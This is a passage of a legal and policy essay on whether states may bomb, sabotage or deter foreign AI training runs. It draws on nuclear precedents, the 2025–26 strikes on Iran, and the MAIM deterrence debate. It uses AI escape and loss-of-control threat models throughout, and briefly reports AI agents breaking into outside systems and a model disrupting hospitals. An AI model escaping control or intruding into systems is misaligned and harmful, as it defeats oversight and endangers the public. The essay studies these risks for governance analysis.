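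According to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), the US government has never adopted preventive force as a legal theory. Senaratne and Mahingoda emphasise the 2002 National Security Strategy, which claimed a right to strike threats before they had fully formed. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. The strategy was a statement of policy, and when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, its formal legal argument was that Iraq had broken the terms of the 1991 ceasefire.

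Some lawyers argue that a threat can be "imminent" without being close in time. Hindustan Times' *Interpreting the right of nations to self-defence* attributes to Dapo Akande and Thomas Liefländer the view that a state could act against a distant threat if it was severe and highly probable and there would be no later chance to remove it. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *The Legality of the Joint Kinetic Operation* (2026) defends that year's strikes on Iran with a similar test, under which a threat becomes imminent when the technical window for preventing a catastrophe is about to close.

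This "last window" test suits a training run fairly well. The weights are probably in one building for the next six weeks, but after an escape they could be anywhere and bombing would no longer work. The test still requires that an armed attack would follow once the window closes, though, and it is hard to identify the attacker when neither the company nor the host state plans to hurt anybody. A court could stretch "armed attack" to cover an accident, but the same rule would then let states bomb a neighbour's badly run virus laboratory. The self-defence claim would be much stronger if the host government were training the model as a weapon and meant to use it as soon as it was ready.

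Gary Corn, formerly the top lawyer at US Cyber Command, and Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor, conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. They make this argument in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which summarises their chapter in a 2024 book. They were thinking mainly of military competition, not a model that escapes. But under the existing rules, an accident would be even harder to classify as an attack.

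### When the danger comes from a private group

States have also claimed a right to use force abroad against private groups, usually terrorists, when the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Turkey made this kind of argument about Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq in 1996, and the United States did so when its troops killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. The *Caroline* raid fits this pattern, since Britain was fighting rebels and not the United States.

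The "unwilling or unable" doctrine remains controversial because it lets a state attack a country that has not attacked anyone. The International Court of Justice has set a high bar for treating a private group's violence as the host state's own. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* explains that sending the group, or being substantially involved in its attacks, can meet that bar, but supplying weapons or logistics is not enough. Supporters of the doctrine reply that a victim should not have to put up with attacks just because the host is weak.

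Terranova supports part of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine but worries about how AI will affect it. Poor countries are the least able to detect or stop a group that uses AI weapons, so a test based on inability would expose them to foreign attack most often. She recommends dropping "unable" and keeping "unwilling". The reform is attractive, but it would leave a victim state with few options if the host state sincerely tried to stop a group and failed.

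In the training-run case, the host is plainly unwilling, but the doctrine does not apply because it requires an armed attack by the private group. The break-ins at Medicare and Hugging Face would not qualify as armed attacks either, because they damaged very little and hurt nobody.

This could change at a later stage, if the model has escaped but still depends on the company's servers and is using them to shut down hospitals in another country. Terranova notes that most states would probably treat cyber operations that injure people or cause significant damage as armed attacks. A state that accepts the doctrine could then argue for a strike on the servers if the host refused to disconnect them. It would still have to explain why an attack that the company did not order, and may be trying to stop, should count as the company's.

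### Sabotage below the level of force

A government that cannot lawfully bomb a data centre might try to sabotage the training run covertly. Corn and Jensen study data poisoning, in which an intruder corrupts a model's training data so that the finished model works badly. They think this would rarely count as a use of force, because it does not break anything or injure anyone. Sabotaging the cooling system so that the chips burn would be much closer to a use of force.

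Sabotage that falls short of force can still break the rule against intervention in another state's affairs. The International Court of Justice has said that, to break this rule, an act must be coercive and must concern something the other state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen therefore look at the saboteur's purpose. If the United States corrupted Chinese data to dictate China's choices or deprive it of a protected right, the act might be unlawful. They believe a carefully designed operation could break no rule of international law, though they say they are not recommending one.

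A safety operation probably could not use this opening. An operation with a more limited purpose is easier to defend, because a state that slows a rival's research by a few months has arguably not forced the rival to decide anything. But the government in our case wants to end the run, overruling the host's decision to let it continue, and that looks like coercion. Poisoning the data could also be reckless, because it might produce a model that is just as capable and even less predictable.

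States also disagree about sovereignty. France says that an unauthorised intrusion into computers on its territory can be unlawful even without coercion. Britain rejects a separate sovereignty rule for cyber operations. Lubin, in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, cites the Pentagon's top lawyer, who said in 2020 that not every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace breaks international law. Countries with strong cyber forces benefit from this looser view. Corn and Jensen's conclusion depends on the looser view, so a French court might well rule their carefully designed operation illegal.

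### Countermeasures

If the sabotage would be unlawful, the government needs a legal excuse for it. It could claim that the sabotage is a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that responds to another state's breach of international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. They would apply to the training run roughly as follows.

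1. Find a breach by the host state. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate foreign states' rights. Albania had not warned shipping about mines in its waters, and 44 British sailors had died. The host in our case knows about the test results, so its knowledge is easy to prove.
2. Demand that the host comply, give notice and offer to negotiate. A state may take urgent measures to protect its rights without giving notice first.
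3. Choose a measure that is proportionate and, where possible, reversible. Locking the company out of its own servers is easier to justify than wiping the weights.
4. Stop when the host complies.

Under the Commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. If the host's duty is to prevent the model from harming foreigners, it breaches that duty only after the model has harmed them, which is too late. Lawyers could look for an earlier breach. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, the Court held that a state must assess an industrial project that may cause significant environmental harm across a border. A host that let the run proceed without any assessment might have broken a similar duty, but no court has extended the rule to AI.

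Secrecy also fits poorly with the purpose of a countermeasure, which is meant to persuade the host state to obey the law. A government that thinks its country's data centre has suffered an ordinary fault will not know that anyone wants it to change course.

### The plea of necessity

The plea of necessity fits better because the host need not have done anything wrong. Under the Commission's articles, a state may excuse a breach of its obligations if the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state cannot use the plea if it helped cause the situation, and no state can use it to excuse an act of aggression.

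Britain's response to the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* is a standard example. The Liberian-registered oil tanker ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, just outside British waters, and oil began to reach the coast. After attempts to save the ship failed, British aircraft bombed it to burn the remaining oil. No state protested. The government gave no legal justification, but the Commission later treated the episode as a case of necessity. It was an easy case because the crew had left, the oil was visibly spilling, and the wreck was not on another country's soil.

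The International Court of Justice was stricter in 1997, in a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint project with Czechoslovakia because it feared for its drinking water and wildlife. The Court accepted that these were essential interests but found the danger too uncertain to excuse breaking the treaty. It also remarked that a danger can count as imminent, however far off, once a state has shown that the harm is certain and inevitable, which could help a government worried about AI.

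Expert opinion that a model will probably escape does not meet the "certain and inevitable" standard. The foreign government would also have to show that an escape would be disastrous, and rule out other remedies, such as asking the company's chip supplier to intervene. If that government was the United States or China, its opponents would say it had contributed to the danger because its own developers had helped create the AI race. Necessity is still probably the most promising argument for non-forcible sabotage. An Australian agency would have a good chance of succeeding with it if the agency had disabled one server to stop an agent that was in the middle of shutting down a hospital.

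### Osirak, Syria and Stuxnet

Attacks on nuclear programmes show how governments apply these rules when they fear a future weapon. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqis and a French engineer. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. Israel said that the reactor was part of a weapons programme and that destroying it before it began operating was self-defence.

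Twelve days later, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. The resolution said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspection, but it imposed no sanctions. The United States voted for the resolution. It argued that there was no evidence Iraq had planned an attack, and that the capacity to destroy another state did not by itself justify defensive force. Those two points would nearly defeat a legal case for bombing a data centre.

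Israel's next raid drew a much quieter reaction. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later concluded was very likely an undeclared reactor. Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the site, and the Council passed no resolution. Senaratne and Mahingoda think the two raids helped make such attacks seem normal. That may be true politically, but the silence after 2007 is poor evidence of a new legal rule, because other governments had little reason to debate the law while Israel had not admitted the attack and Syria denied what had been hit.

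Stuxnet, the best-known act of cyber sabotage, attracted even less formal legal argument. Security researchers discovered the malicious software in 2010. It had infected the computers that controlled centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Stuxnet sped the centrifuges up from their normal rate of about 1,064 turns a second to 1,410, and at other times slowed them almost to a stop, while operators saw normal readings. Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, probably because Stuxnet had damaged them. Journalists and researchers attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted it.

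Many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force because it physically destroyed equipment, but Corn and Jensen observe that no state has made that claim, not even Iran. Victims may keep quiet to hide their weaknesses or to preserve their own freedom to do the same. Secret sabotage therefore leaves other states unsure what the law permits. Stuxnet also spread to roughly 100,000 computers, most of which had nothing to do with uranium enrichment. Similar software released against an AI cluster could spread to other systems too, including hospitals in the country that released it.

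### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel hit nuclear sites and military bases and killed scientists. The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on three nuclear sites, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Israel described the campaign as self-defence, and the United States said it was defending Israel.

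Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent made the fear of a bomb reasonable. But Senaratne and Mahingoda point out that the IAEA had no evidence Iran was actually making a weapon, and the United States was negotiating with Iran when Israel attacked. Even under the "last window" test, it is hard to argue that no other options remained. The Council met but did not condemn the strikes, although it had condemned Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq. The United States, which had joined the attack, could have vetoed any resolution.

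On 28 February 2026 the two countries attacked again, on a much larger scale, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Negotiators had met in Geneva days earlier, and Omani mediators expected technical talks the following week. Just Security reported that American missiles hit a school and killed around 170 people, most of them children.

The American legal explanation changed over the next two months. *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC* (McBrien, 2026) reports that a letter to the Security Council on 10 March called the attacks "necessary and proportionate" self-defence. The letter mentioned an imminent threat but relied heavily on Iran's conduct since 1979. A week later, the head of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat. In April, the State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International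 Law* argued that the strikes were part of an armed conflict that was already years old. On that theory, the United States did not need to show that a new attack was coming.

The State Department's argument has serious problems. The rules on when an armed conflict exists determine how soldiers must treat prisoners and civilians, but not who was entitled to use force first. Just Security also points out that the Trump administration had announced the end of the 2025 war and claimed credit for ending it. If governments accepted the argument, two rivals with a history of cyberattacks could each claim to be in a continuing conflict and treat the other's data centres as targets.

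The Jerusalem Institute of Justice offers a different defence, which treats two years of smaller attacks by Iran and its allies as one continuing armed attack. Some lawyers accept this method in principle, but anyone using it must still show that Iran was responsible for what its allies did. *Over 100 international law experts warn* (Dannenbaum, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) calls the February strikes a clear violation of the Charter. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, writing in Just Security, were more sympathetic to the attackers' fears but conceded that the separate American claim required a "very loose reading" of the law. They suggested that the mild response of some Western governments showed wider dissatisfaction with the rules on force. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* rejects that interpretation and calls the war aggression, and its argument is the stronger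 one under current law.

### What the attacks achieved

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that fear of retaliation or international criticism did little to deter attacks on nuclear facilities. They studied every instance from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, another state's facilities. Attacks were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when the states' foreign policies conflicted.

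Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated the effect of earlier violence at 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so the link is unlikely to be due to chance. A separate team reran the analysis with the original data and got the same figures. This confirms the calculation, but not that the theory would hold for AI. If it did, the most likely target would be a rival's project, whether or not that project was the most dangerous.

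Evidence on whether the attacks worked is thinner. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted the facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars, when the attacker was also bombing many other targets. Good Authority counted only two peacetime strikes before 2025, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria.

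The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer re-examined Osirak in 2011 using new Iraqi sources. She found that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb before the raid but had no determined weapons programme, and that Saddam Hussein secretly started one afterwards. Losing the reactor forced his scientists to enrich uranium instead, which was slower and harder, and they wasted much time and money. But by 1991 they were close to being able to build a weapon. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, concludes more generally that strikes can halt a programme for a time but may drive it underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

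Defenders of the raid reasonably answer that Iraq did not have a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and might have had one if it had kept the reactor. No one can know whether it would have. Inspectors were visiting Osirak, and it would have been difficult to divert its fuel or make plutonium there unnoticed, so the reactor may have been less useful to Iraq than Israel feared. But a leader willing to start a secret programme after the raid might also have started one without it.

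Syria is the strongest example in favor of such attacks. It never rebuilt the reactor, and Islamic State seized much of the surrounding province during the civil war. But Syria had far less money and expertise than Iraq, and the war would have wrecked most long-term projects even without the attack.

The bombing of Iran reduced what the country could do at its known nuclear sites but left outsiders knowing much less about the rest of its program. It destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating in June 2025. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair the bombed sites, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. But the uranium that Iran had already enriched close to weapons grade is missing, and Murphy reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the most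 recent quarter. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss 2026) reports that the bombing began on the day inspectors were due to make their first visit to an enrichment plant whose exact location they still do not know.

An attack on an AI project could end in the same way. Destroying a careless company's large cluster might delay its country for years if the country could not buy replacements. But the company would keep its research, its staff and possibly a copy of the half-trained weights. Its government might then take over the work and move it to a secret military site, where nobody outside would see the results of safety tests. The government would also have a reason to hurry.

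### Whether waiting for imminence would be too late

Critics of the traditional test say it makes a state wait until action is useless. Senaratne and Mahingoda describe this argument, though they reject it. Once a hostile state has nuclear weapons, the argument goes, attacking its programme may be pointless or suicidal, so the legal test should include growing capability as well as the timing of an attack. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that governments should weigh how soon an attack would come, its probability and scale, and the chance of a later opportunity to stop it. He was writing about terrorists, but these factors could all apply to AI.

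The argument for acting early is in one respect stronger for a model that might escape control than for a bomb. A government that owns a bomb can still be deterred from using it, but an escaped model could have copies on thousands of computers that no government could recall. The last chance to stop it might pass weeks before anyone was hurt. If Barnett and Scher are right that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, a rule that forbids action until an attack is about to begin could be disastrous.

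Governments would be acting on guesses about which projects are dangerous. Suppose intelligence agencies identify ten projects, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and their estimates are correct. Bombing all ten would, on average, prevent one catastrophe and hit nine projects that would not have caused one. Some people would accept that if the catastrophe were extinction. But the agencies may be badly wrong, as they were about Iraq in 2003, and any of the attacks could start a war between nuclear powers.

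Any state could also use a looser rule. China could point to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face and claim that the last chance to prevent something worse was closing. In the Mail & Guardian's *Khamenei killing puts limits of self-defence under UN Charter to the test* (2026), Chris Gevers, a South African law professor, warns that if capability alone is enough to justify force, states "effectively decide for themselves when the Charter constraints apply". That objection seems decisive against bombing, but it is weaker against reversible sabotage, where a mistake would delay a company's work by some weeks.

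Existing law gives a government few grounds to act against an AI project at an early stage. Lubin finds that the Charter barely regulates how states develop weapons in peacetime, and the International Court of Justice said in 1986 that no general rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one. The host state in our case may therefore be breaking no law while the run continues, while a government that bombed the data centre would violate the ban on the use of force, one of the most important rules in international law. Under a treaty that banned certain training runs, continuing the run would be a breach, so other parties could respond with countermeasures before the model had harmed anybody. Force would still require the Council's approval, a valid claim of self-defence or the host's consent. The draft article on Protective Actions is meant to secure that consent in advance.

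## Deterrence through the threat of sabotage

Neither the Security Council nor an inspection agency can stop an American or Chinese AI project against the will of its government. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that the two countries could restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that discouraged nuclear attack in the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the training-data company Scale AI.

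### A threat that needs no authority

The argument for MAIM starts from the danger that one state's superintelligence project poses to its rivals. If the state kept control of the superintelligence, it might develop new weapons fast enough to overpower every other country, perhaps even to disarm a nuclear power. If it lost control, every country would be in danger, including its allies. Rivals have a reason to stop the project in both cases, and promises of good behaviour would not remove that reason. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would reassure Russia.

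The threat of sabotage is meant mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. If China is six months behind the United States, it can roughly keep up while progress is steady, but not if American developers do ten years of research in those six months.

A state that felt threatened would respond in stages. It would start with covert sabotage, escalate to overt cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with a mild response gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether that response is enough.

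Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose ways to make the threat less likely to cause a war. States would tell each other which projects they would attack and how far they would go. They would build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would agree on ways to verify what happens inside the data centres, and would avoid fortifying their projects heavily, because a rival could take that as preparation for a bid for dominance. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the simplest forms of MAIM need no new treaty.

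MAIM gives nobody the authority to intervene. Each capable state judges for itself whether a rival's project is dangerous, chooses a response and carries it out, and no one reviews the decision afterwards. States without strong cyber forces or missiles have no say, although an escaped model could harm them too. A mistaken judgement could trigger an attack as easily as a correct one. Unlike MAD, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat to act first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

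They also argue that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Existing law gives that claim little support when no armed attack is under way, but they expect international norms to change as governments come to understand the danger.

It is not always clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written for a wider public, predicts that MAIM will become the "default regime". Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the original paper blurs the two. A commenter under their essay, who apparently worked on the paper, concedes that it could have been clearer. The commenter predicts that states will be able and willing to cripple a threatening project, and recommends that they keep their projects open to attack as the technology changes.

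### When sabotage looks worthwhile

An example with invented numbers shows how a government might make the choice. Country A is watching an AI project in country B. If the project ends in disaster for A, whether through domination by B or a loss of control, A loses 1,000 units. Sabotage would halve the chance of disaster. It would also carry a 5 per cent risk of a war in which A would lose 800 units, for an expected loss of 40. Lesser harms, such as exposed spies and lost trade, would add another 10.

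If p is A's estimate of the chance of disaster, its expected losses are:

- if it lets the project continue: 1,000 × p
- if it sabotages the project: 50 + 500 × p

| A's estimate of the danger | Expected loss if the project continues | Expected loss with sabotage | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 70 | Let it continue |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | No difference |
| 20% | 200 | 150 | Sabotage |

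Sabotage is worthwhile for A only if A puts the danger above 10 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the risk of war, and would rise to 42 per cent if that risk were 25 per cent.

Now suppose that A estimates the danger at 20 per cent and B estimates it at 4 per cent. Using its own estimate, B's government calculates that A would lose more by attacking (70) than by waiting (40). It decides that A is bluffing and carries on. When A attacks, B sees no danger great enough to justify the attack, concludes that A wanted to cripple a competitor, and prepares to retaliate.

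B could just as easily overestimate A's alarm. A might put the danger at only 4 per cent and have no plan to attack, while B believes that A is alarmed and moves its project to a fortified site. A might then take the move as a sign that B is seeking dominance, raise its estimate to 20 per cent, and attack.

Experts would estimate the terms of this calculation very differently. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND and Perry World House collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not end nuclear deterrence. An attacker could not realistically rehearse destroying a whole nuclear arsenal, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off the internet. If Fearon is right, a rival's lead is much less threatening than Hendrycks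 and colleagues suggest, though the danger of an AI escaping everyone's control would remain.

In another chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that a government might strike first because it feared a disarming attack, even if that fear was mistaken. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military potential of its AI, but notes that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to do so.

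Leaders could also underestimate the danger. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, splits the case for MAIM into premises and gives the first a probability of about 70 per cent. That premise depends largely on whether China's leaders come to take the prospect of American dominance seriously. If two more premises each had a 70 per cent probability, given that the earlier ones held, the probability of all three holding would be about 34 per cent (0.7³).

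### Red lines and early warning

State A's threat to sabotage state B's AI project can restrain B only if B knows which activities would provoke an attack and A notices them in time. B must also believe that A would act and that the sabotage would set the project back far enough to matter. B must also expect A to hold back if B complies.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that developers will approach this line gradually. Suppose AI systems do a tenth of a laboratory's research this year, a third next year and nearly all of it the year after. A rival may be unable to say on which day the laboratory crossed the line. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make automated research possible, does not help much. A model that is better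 at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too, so the earlier line would also cover a great deal of commercial work.

This problem may already exist. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the cycle of AI improving AI may be in its early stages, because coding agents now do much of the engineering.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague red line can still work. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a gradual rise in automation is harder to recognize than a national blackout. Regular talks between governments, which Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend, would help more if the two sides could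 agree on a measure of automation, such as how many research tasks AI systems complete without human approval.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that even a clear line is useless if other states can't tell whether a project has crossed it. Developers themselves struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after the main training run, so a foreign government would find prediction even harder. MIRI adds that a recursion might be over before a rival could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years. That would leave time for some response, but no one has observed a full recursion, so a nervous government might plan for a faster one and attack early.

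Under the original MAIM plan, the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage and build up to verification, and they say poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous. They are right about the race, but that does not show that MAIM can work with poor visibility.

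Slowing projects down could even make this problem worse. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND and Perry World House collection that the most dangerous period is the one before very advanced AI arrives, when states are unsure how far their rivals have got, so a quicker and more transparent race might be safer. On her view, sabotage that delays a project without revealing much about it would prolong the uncertainty. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, takes nearly the opposite position in the same volume. He says haste is already making companies cut corners on safety, so a delay could be valuable. Successful sabotage under MAIM could therefore reduce the danger Brundage describes while increasing the one that worries Kreps.

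### Whether the threat is believable

A state that threatens a nuclear power has to consider how that power would retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Most governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage, so the attacker would have to overcome that view at home and abroad.

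Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think this could change if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to stop an unfavourable change in the balance of power. But by the time an intelligence explosion was that obvious, sabotage might be too late to stop it.

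Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little encouragement to spy on a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks, since this is their job even when the stakes are low. This makes it more plausible that states would be able to sabotage a rival's project, but it is weaker evidence that a president would order an attack that might start a war.

China might also see no need to attack. Mueller suggests in his chapter that China could let American companies bear the cost of being first, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China could probably steal a leading American model and stay competitive. The reply under their essay treats this theft as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft could reduce the fear of domination, but it would leave the original project running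 and give a second country a possibly uncontrollable model.

Covert attacks lower the risk of retaliation but send a less clear message. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably say that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who attacked, because the prospect of losing the project deters it anyway. But they also say that early attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line, and an attack can hardly do that if the victim blames faulty equipment or the wrong country.

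### How much delay is enough

Critics also doubt that sabotage would set a project back far enough. David Abecassis, writing for MIRI, notes that developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier version of a model, so interference might only delay them. In the war games he had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, but both kept making progress. He had not yet seen even open attacks halt development in a game. He acknowledges that this is a small sample. A game's results also depend on what its designers assume about sabotage.

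Hendrycks and Khoja point to serious weaknesses in real AI projects: most laboratories have lax security, data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on research. Even so, the sabotage of Iran's enrichment programme with Stuxnet did not stop Iran from expanding it.

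A threat of delay may not deter anyone. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, observed in March 2025 that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed by a rival. In the invented example, B gives up all the gains it hoped for if it stops, but may still have half its original chance of success if it continues and A sabotages the project. B therefore does better by continuing, unless continuing is very expensive.

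A would therefore need to threaten something that B values apart from the project. MIRI describes this as moving from denial (making the project likely to fail) to punishment (making B regret trying). Attacking targets unrelated to AI would be punishment, and would carry a much greater risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If other states made their most severe threats against the riskiest methods, the rival might choose safer ones. And if it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, other states would learn more about its intentions. This is a good case that MAIM could slow a race, but it doesn't show that a state would give up a project it considered essential to its survival.

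Even that benefit could fade as defences improve. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) favours deterrence over racing because each side slows the other down instead of speeding itself up. But it warns that if projects became secure against cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missiles could stop them, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. States would then have to choose between accepting the project and openly attacking a nuclear power.

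MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor than a model's abilities, and an earlier line would give states more time to respond. But states would give up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that better verification could support earlier lines, but they do not make MAIM depend on such lines.

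### What the rival gets for complying

A state has little reason to stop its AI project if it expects its rival to attack anyway or to continue its own project. Mueller notes that promises of restraint can also lack credibility, because a government can abandon an agreement or change its intentions. The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal is an obvious example.

Measures that would reassure a rival, including inspections, can also expose a project to attack. Leaving a data centre unprotected, for example, would show that B is not preparing to dominate anyone, but it would also invite attacks from others. Mueller doubts that the US government could easily keep American AI vulnerable deliberately, because it belongs to several private companies and much of it has backups.

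Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept verification, and that verification can then support enforceable agreements. They do not explain what would stop the stronger state from attacking a rival that had complied. The stronger state might hold back because its own project would also be vulnerable to retaliation, but only if the two sides could do each other similar damage.

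Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could reject MAIM by threatening massive retaliation for any attack, fortifying its data centres and hiding its progress. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear agreement on red lines and responses. The strategy would keep open the chance of an American victory, and that prospect would give China a reason to attack.

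### Preparing to survive the race

Some of the critics at RAND would rather make sabotage pointless. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry better able to withstand attack and to develop defences against new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. They draw on measures that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. A country confident that it could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack first.

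Rendall and colleagues put more emphasis on safety. They think China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence, and want the United States to avoid provoking a race and to improve AI safety, both alone and with others. If they are right about China, open threats against its data centres could encourage Beijing to start the kind of secret, fortified project that MAIM is supposed to deter.

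Resilience conflicts directly with the advice to keep projects vulnerable. In the example, suppose B protects its project so well that sabotage would reduce the chance of disaster by only a fifth. If A put that chance at 20 per cent, it would now expect to lose 210 units by attacking and 200 by waiting, so it would let the project continue. War would be less likely, but a project that really was about to escape control would also continue. Frelinger and Mueller acknowledge this limit, saying that their strategy is not meant to slow the development of AI.

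## Proposed treaties and agencies with power to stop AI development

Rivals that threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects have no shared rule about which projects are forbidden, and nobody to judge accusations. A treaty could provide both, and researchers have drafted several since 2021. The hardest part to design is how to enforce a decision to stop a project, because an agency that can only ask a powerful host state to act can do little more than the Security Council. The United States faced the same problem in 1946, when it proposed international control of nuclear energy.

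### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created a commission to work out how to keep nuclear energy peaceful. On 14 June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage the dangerous stages of nuclear work in every country, from uranium mining onward, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock only after the system was working.

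Baruch took most of this from a report overseen that spring by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company. Their scheme relied on early warning. If only the Authority could lawfully run an enrichment plant, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess its purpose. Other countries would have perhaps a year to react before the violator had a bomb.

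Baruch also wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance, and he wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over them. Acheson thought this would achieve nothing, because the only way to punish a great power that was building bombs was to go to war with it, whatever the voting rules were.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the reverse order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He refused to give up the veto. The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes in the United Nations, and under Baruch's plan foreign inspectors would have surveyed its mines while the Americans still had their bombs. That July, during the negotiations, the United States exploded two atomic bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll.

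The commission endorsed the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

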